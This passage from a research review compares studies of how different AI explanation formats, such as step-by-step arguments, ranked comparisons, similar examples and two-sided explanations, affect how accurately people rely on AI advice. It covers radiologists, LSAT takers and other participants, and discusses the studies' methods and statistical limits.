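Doctors often compare several possible diseases before they settle on one (differential diagnosis), so a contrastive explanation might suit them better than the public. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis, a ranked comparison of five diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument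 for one diagnosis.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind that eye and masses in her liver. The comparison listed metastatic carcinoma first and gave reasons why lymphoma and three other conditions were less likely. It did not include the correct diagnosis, a melanoma that began in the eye. The step-by-step argument took account of the long-standing blindness and reached melanoma.

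| | Diagnosis | Comparison of five | Step-by-step argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first answer was correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis that had a wrong explanation | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step argument improved significantly on no AI. It also did better than the diagnosis alone (p = 0.04) and the comparison (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists could find the faulty step in an argument, while a list of five looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of anything else.

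However, GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Its first answer was wrong in four cases with the argument and in seven with the comparison, so readers of the comparison received worse advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all formats, the radiologists' accuracy was 94% with the argument, 96% with the comparison and 90% with the diagnosis alone, and the argument had no significant advantage. Another analysis, which adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors, still favoured the argument. Adjusting for the radiologists' backgrounds reduced the argument's lead over the comparison from 9.7 points to 3.9, which was no longer significant.

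The 80% figure is harder to dismiss because it describes what radiologists did after receiving wrong advice. It rests on very few cases, which differed between groups. Even so, a ranked list with reasons against the lower options can evidently lead people to stick with the top one. In three of the seven cases where the comparison's first answer was wrong, the right answer was further down the list. Comparisons did not reduce overreliance in the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues either.

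In the "diagnosis" condition, GPT-4 gave more than a recommendation. Its output averaged 63 words and often restated the patient's symptoms, so it may have looked like an explanation.

Specialisation did not change the pattern much. On cases in their own field, specialists gained 13.0 points from the step-by-step argument and 3.7 from the comparison, but only the gain from the argument was significant. The 57 general radiologists also did better with the argument than with the comparison (p = 0.011). Participants could name more than one speciality, so the two groups overlap, and comparing them is not a reliable test of whether specialists are harder to mislead.

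### Human-written and contrastive explanations in the field

No field study seems to have compared human-written with model-generated explanations, or contrastive with one-sided ones. Lane and colleagues' evaluators did real screening work, but GPT-4 wrote every narrative, and each supported a single recommendation. Spitzer and colleagues tested a contrastive format on experienced professionals, but used published cases rather than patients awaiting care.

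In the chest X-ray experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, three radiologists made the explanations by drawing the boxes and choosing the typical examples, but the doctors believed that an AI had produced them. The experiment had no set of boxes from real software for comparison, so its results cannot show whether human authorship made a difference.

According to Okoone's article, the innovation study's researchers have proposed giving evaluators reasons both to accept and to reject each entry. This might reduce false negatives, since an evaluator about to follow a wrong rejection would also see the case for the project. As with other two-sided explanations, the gain would depend on whether evaluators can recognise the weaker argument.

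## Why do studies of explanation type disagree?

Explanations with the same name can contain different information, which probably accounts for one of the sharpest conflicts between studies. Results also depend on how often the AI is wrong, what the control group sees and whether people answer before they get advice. Some of the disagreement is also due to chance, because many experiments had only about 20 people in each group.

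### Two experiments with similar examples

An AI can explain its answer by showing similar cases from its training data. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found that such examples helped people stay accurate when the AI was wrong. By contrast, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) linked examples to more reliance on wrong recommendations.

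Chen and colleagues observed 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with help from an AI that was wrong about six. For eight cases, the explanation showed how much each input had counted towards the AI's answer. For the other eight, it showed two similar cases.

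Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people, mostly students and paid online workers, to identify the birds in 12 photographs. For each photograph, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong about five of the photographs. One group saw only the recommendation, and the other groups also saw highlighted parts of the photograph, two similar photographs, or both.

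Chen and colleagues reported accuracy, whereas Casolin and colleagues reported how often people corrected a wrong first answer or kept a right one. The counts that Chen and colleagues published make it possible to compare the two studies on the same measures:

| | Chen: weighted inputs | Chen: examples | Casolin: highlights | Casolin: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong first answer after right advice | 71% | 62% | 33% | 49% |
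| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 42% | 63% | 84% | 79% |

The results still point in opposite directions, so the choice of measure does not explain the conflict. However, each of Chen and colleagues' percentages is based on only 31 to 42 decisions, and the difference between 84% and 79% in Casolin and colleagues' study was not statistically significant. Casolin and colleagues found more clearly that people who saw examples, with or without highlights, kept fewer right answers than people who saw only the recommendation (89%). Chen and colleagues could not have found this because they had no recommendation-only condition.

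The most likely reason for the conflict is that the studies' examples contained different information. For each similar case, Chen and colleagues showed the true answer and the AI's answer, so participants could see when the AI had been wrong. Casolin and colleagues left this information out because they wanted the examples and the highlights to be equally informative.

In Chen and colleagues' study, people saw examples alongside 78 wrong recommendations. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both examples, and people gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25%), close to the 21% they achieved with weighted inputs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing the AI's past mistakes, not from the examples themselves.

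Without this information, a similar photograph can make a wrong answer look more plausible. In a second task, Casolin and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's answer from its explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, people predicted its answer correctly 34 percentage points more often with good examples than with good highlights. The examples helped people predict the AI's answer but didn't help them know when to reject it.

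The studies also differed in when participants saw the AI's advice. Casolin and colleagues' participants saw it straight after answering, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Chen and colleagues' participants had answered in an earlier round and often did not recognise the cases when they saw them again, so some of their changed answers may have had nothing to do with the AI.

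### How people decide to overrule the AI

Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and found three ways that intuition led participants to overrule the AI. Some had a strong feeling about the answer, such as one who ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew that private haulage can pay well. Others used their knowledge of the task to find fault with the explanation, such as when the AI gave weight to "university" but not to "adjunct". Participants also overruled the AI when they saw signs that it was unreliable, such as mistakes on similar cases.

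Weighted inputs can weaken a person's own intuition. One participant said the coloured words led them to scan the biography instead of reading it. In the income task, people who saw weighted inputs abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one eight times. In five of those cases, they said their own feeling about the answer was weak. The weights also gave people trivial reasons to reject right answers, such as thinking that occupation should have counted slightly more.

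People found examples easier to ignore before they had formed a view, and they sometimes learned something useful from them. One participant changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher" after a similar biography helped them recognise an organisation.

This account fits the conflicting results from Casolin and colleagues, whose examples gave no sign of the AI's past mistakes. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that what people say while deciding does not prove what caused their decision. Thinking aloud may also have made participants more careful than usual.

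### The share of wrong recommendations

Researchers often show participants more mistakes than the AI would normally make, because they need enough of them to measure overreliance. Chen and colleagues' models were 81% and 75% accurate on new data, but only 62.5% accurate on the cases selected for participants. A higher share of mistakes favours explanations that make people follow the AI less, as in Le and colleagues' house-price experiment.

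Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult questions from the law-school admission test (LSAT). People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared arguments for both right and wrong answers, so the advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, and would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

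With ordinary advice, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 66% of the time when it was right and rejected it 44% of the time when it was wrong. These rates imply an accuracy of about 78% after right advice (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.66) and 16% after wrong advice (0.36 × 0.44), which average to 47%, close to the measured result. If the advice had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have scored about 72%. That would have doubled their accuracy instead of adding ten points, although they could have scored 90% by copying the advice.

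The error rate also affects which form of advice looks best. Bo and colleagues tested a warning to verify the advice, highlights on words the model was unsure about, and advice that left readers to work out which answer it supported. The last two columns show how often people would choose correctly between following and rejecting the AI if it were right in 50% or 90% of the cases where they disagreed with it.

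| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right choices at 50% | Right choices at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Warning | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Leaving out the answer looked better than ordinary advice at 50% and worse at 90%. The warning did best at both error rates, but it did not reliably help in a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar.

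The type of error matters as well as the number of errors. In the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues, for instance, the comparison was between two wrong options whenever the AI was wrong.

### Two measures of misplaced trust

Even the same data can support opposite conclusions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers chose problems that most participants could not solve, so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

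Palod and colleagues measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Readers can use the paper's other figures to calculate overreliance, the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

| | False trust | Overreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 53% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 44% | 58% | 58% |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 55% | 60% |
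| Two-sided explanation | 41% | 47% | 60% |

One-sided explanations lowered false trust but raised overreliance. People accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, but the increase was larger for right answers (from 61% to 75%). Palod and colleagues concluded that one-sided explanations and reasoning persuade people without informing them, but the gain in accuracy suggests that they were at least slightly informative.

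People over-relied on the AI least when they saw two-sided explanations, even though its answer stayed visible, so hiding the answer cannot be the reason. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The difference between 53% and 47% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Control conditions, feedback and payment

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend that the control condition show the AI's confidence as well as its answer, because confidence alone may help people decide when to trust the AI. They did this in an experiment where people with legal or administrative training checked claims against non-disclosure agreements. The model was right about 90% of the time.

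| | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 77% | 14% |
| The same, with feedback | 84% | 27% |
| With feedback and highlights | 87% | 15% |
| With feedback and training examples | 86% | 15% |

Feedback made people significantly more accurate when the model was right (p = 0.03). If the researchers had compared highlights with the first version, they might have credited the explanation with a gain of 10 points, 7 of which came with feedback alone. The last column is less reliable because each of its percentages is based on only about two dozen decisions.

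This study also found evidence of underreliance. In the cases in the table where the model was right, people were wrong 13–23% of the time. In the versions without explanations, participants had to choose to see the model's prediction, and they did so for only slightly more than half of the claims. Some of them therefore ignored the model without considering its answer, a kind of underreliance that an experiment would miss if it displayed the prediction automatically.

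Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also found problems with the answer key. In a follow-up using claims the model had supposedly got wrong, one of the researchers reviewed 29 responses and changed the official answer in 11 cases. Some decisions that look like overreliance may therefore be correct. Errors in the key are especially likely to affect results on the AI's mistakes, because a correct AI answer can be wrongly counted as a mistake.

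Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether showing people the AI's confidence improves their decisions. On visual puzzles, people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option had the highest accuracy of any group (60.5%), but not by a reliable margin. On LSAT questions, they did no better than people who saw only the AI's answer (47% versus 48.5%).

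Their puzzle experiments also suggest that answering first reduces the effect of advice. When 27 people answered before seeing the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37% to 50%. A later explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In a second experiment, people who answered only once scored 25% without AI and 54–61% with it. This gain was much larger even though the AI was less accurate. However, the two experiments also used different puzzles and participants.

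Payment may change how carefully people check advice. Casolin and colleagues paid online workers five cents for each correct final answer, but gave students coffee or course credit regardless of their score. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for both the first and the second answer. They warn that some people may have changed their answer just to improve their chance of winning one of the bonuses, which would look like reliance on the AI.

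### Can a difference be credited to the author?

Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment seems to contradict the earlier finding that whether a person or a model wrote the explanation makes no reliable difference to accuracy. Eighty people answered ten questions with recommendations from ChatGPT-5 that were right 60% of the time.

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Total accuracy |
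|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. But the expert explanations were ones that Bansal and colleagues had condensed to at most two sentences for their own experiment. If ChatGPT-5's explanations were longer or covered more of the answer options, that could explain the difference. Each group also had only 20 people, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which suggests a reporting mistake.

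A factorial experiment could separate authorship from everything else that tends to change with it, by testing every combination of several properties. Each participant would see the same questions and recommendations, with an explanation that differs in four ways:

- author: a person or a model
- format: a highlighted passage or a paragraph
- length: for example, 30 or 120 words
- quality: high or low, as rated by judges who do not know the author

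This gives 16 versions. Within each version, the human and model texts would need similar quality ratings, and both sets would have to include arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones. Everyone would receive the same information about who wrote the explanation. A separate group would see only the recommendation and its confidence.

Suppose each person sees eight wrong recommendations, and individual rates of overreliance have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A study would then need about 780 people, or 49 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between human and model authors. The same sample could also be used to compare format, length and quality. Detecting an equally large difference in the effect of authorship between long and short texts would take about four times as many people.

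Matching human and model explanations for quality is not always the right choice, because it removes any advantage one has from being more accurate. An organisation choosing between a writer and a model would want to compare the texts they normally produce. That comparison would show which explanations to use but not why they work, and the result might not hold for another writer or model.

### Differences between participants

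Results may also depend on who takes part. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, reliance differed between explanation types only among people who did at least as well as the AI when working alone. Palod and colleagues found that the model's reasoning or a summary of it was most useful to people familiar with a problem, while two-sided explanations were most useful to people who felt unable to solve it. An average over both groups would depend on how many people the researchers recruited from each.

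Chen and colleagues suggest that examples with known answers especially help people who know little about the task, because they can still notice the AI's past mistakes. The five participants who scored lowest alone improved from 44% to 53% with examples. But people chosen for their low scores would probably do somewhat better on a second attempt anyway. The participants also had experience with machine learning, which may have made the warning signs easier for them to interpret than for most people.

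In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and colleagues (2025) asked 698 people to rank six explanations of an AI's decision by preference, with each person judging one scenario. Overall, people preferred a complete list of reasons to contrastive explanations. But when the AI refused a loan, they preferred to be told what would have changed the decision or how a successful applicant differed.

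These were preferences about hypothetical decisions, so they do not show which explanation would help people judge better. In Chen and colleagues' study, seven of the 11 people who preferred weighted inputs were more accurate with examples.

### Do older results apply to newer models?

Most of these experiments used models that are now out of date. On the contract task used by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, an older model scored 60 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed answers and false alarms, while the newer one they trained scored 84. They argue that researchers should recheck a task whenever models improve, because a very weak AI is not worth consulting and a nearly perfect one may not need a person to review each answer.

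As AI becomes more accurate, estimates from experiments where half the advice is wrong become less relevant to everyday use, although people may also check its advice less carefully. Better writing could hide the AI's remaining mistakes or help readers find them.

Cohen and colleagues found mixed results for model-generated explanations. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people correct wrong answers to LSAT questions, though people still failed to correct more than half of them. On visual puzzles, people who read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). Readers may find it easier to check a verbal argument than a description of shapes, but the two tasks also used different models, which could also explain the different results.

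Nobody seems to have repeated the main experiments with human participants and a model released in 2026. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a simulated replication in which 14 AI models replaced Chen and colleagues' participants. On the income task, all 14 tended to reproduce the human ranking, with examples best, no AI help second and weighted inputs last. The result was statistically clear for eight of them. On the biography task, the models did so well without help that explanations had little room to make a difference.

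The simulation does not show that the human result would replicate. The original ranking for the income task came from 13 people, whose accuracy with weighted inputs and with no AI differed by only half a percentage point. The simulation also cannot show how people would respond to explanations written by a current model. Researchers could test both by giving new participants the old explanations and a current model's explanations for the same recommendations, including incorrect recommendations.
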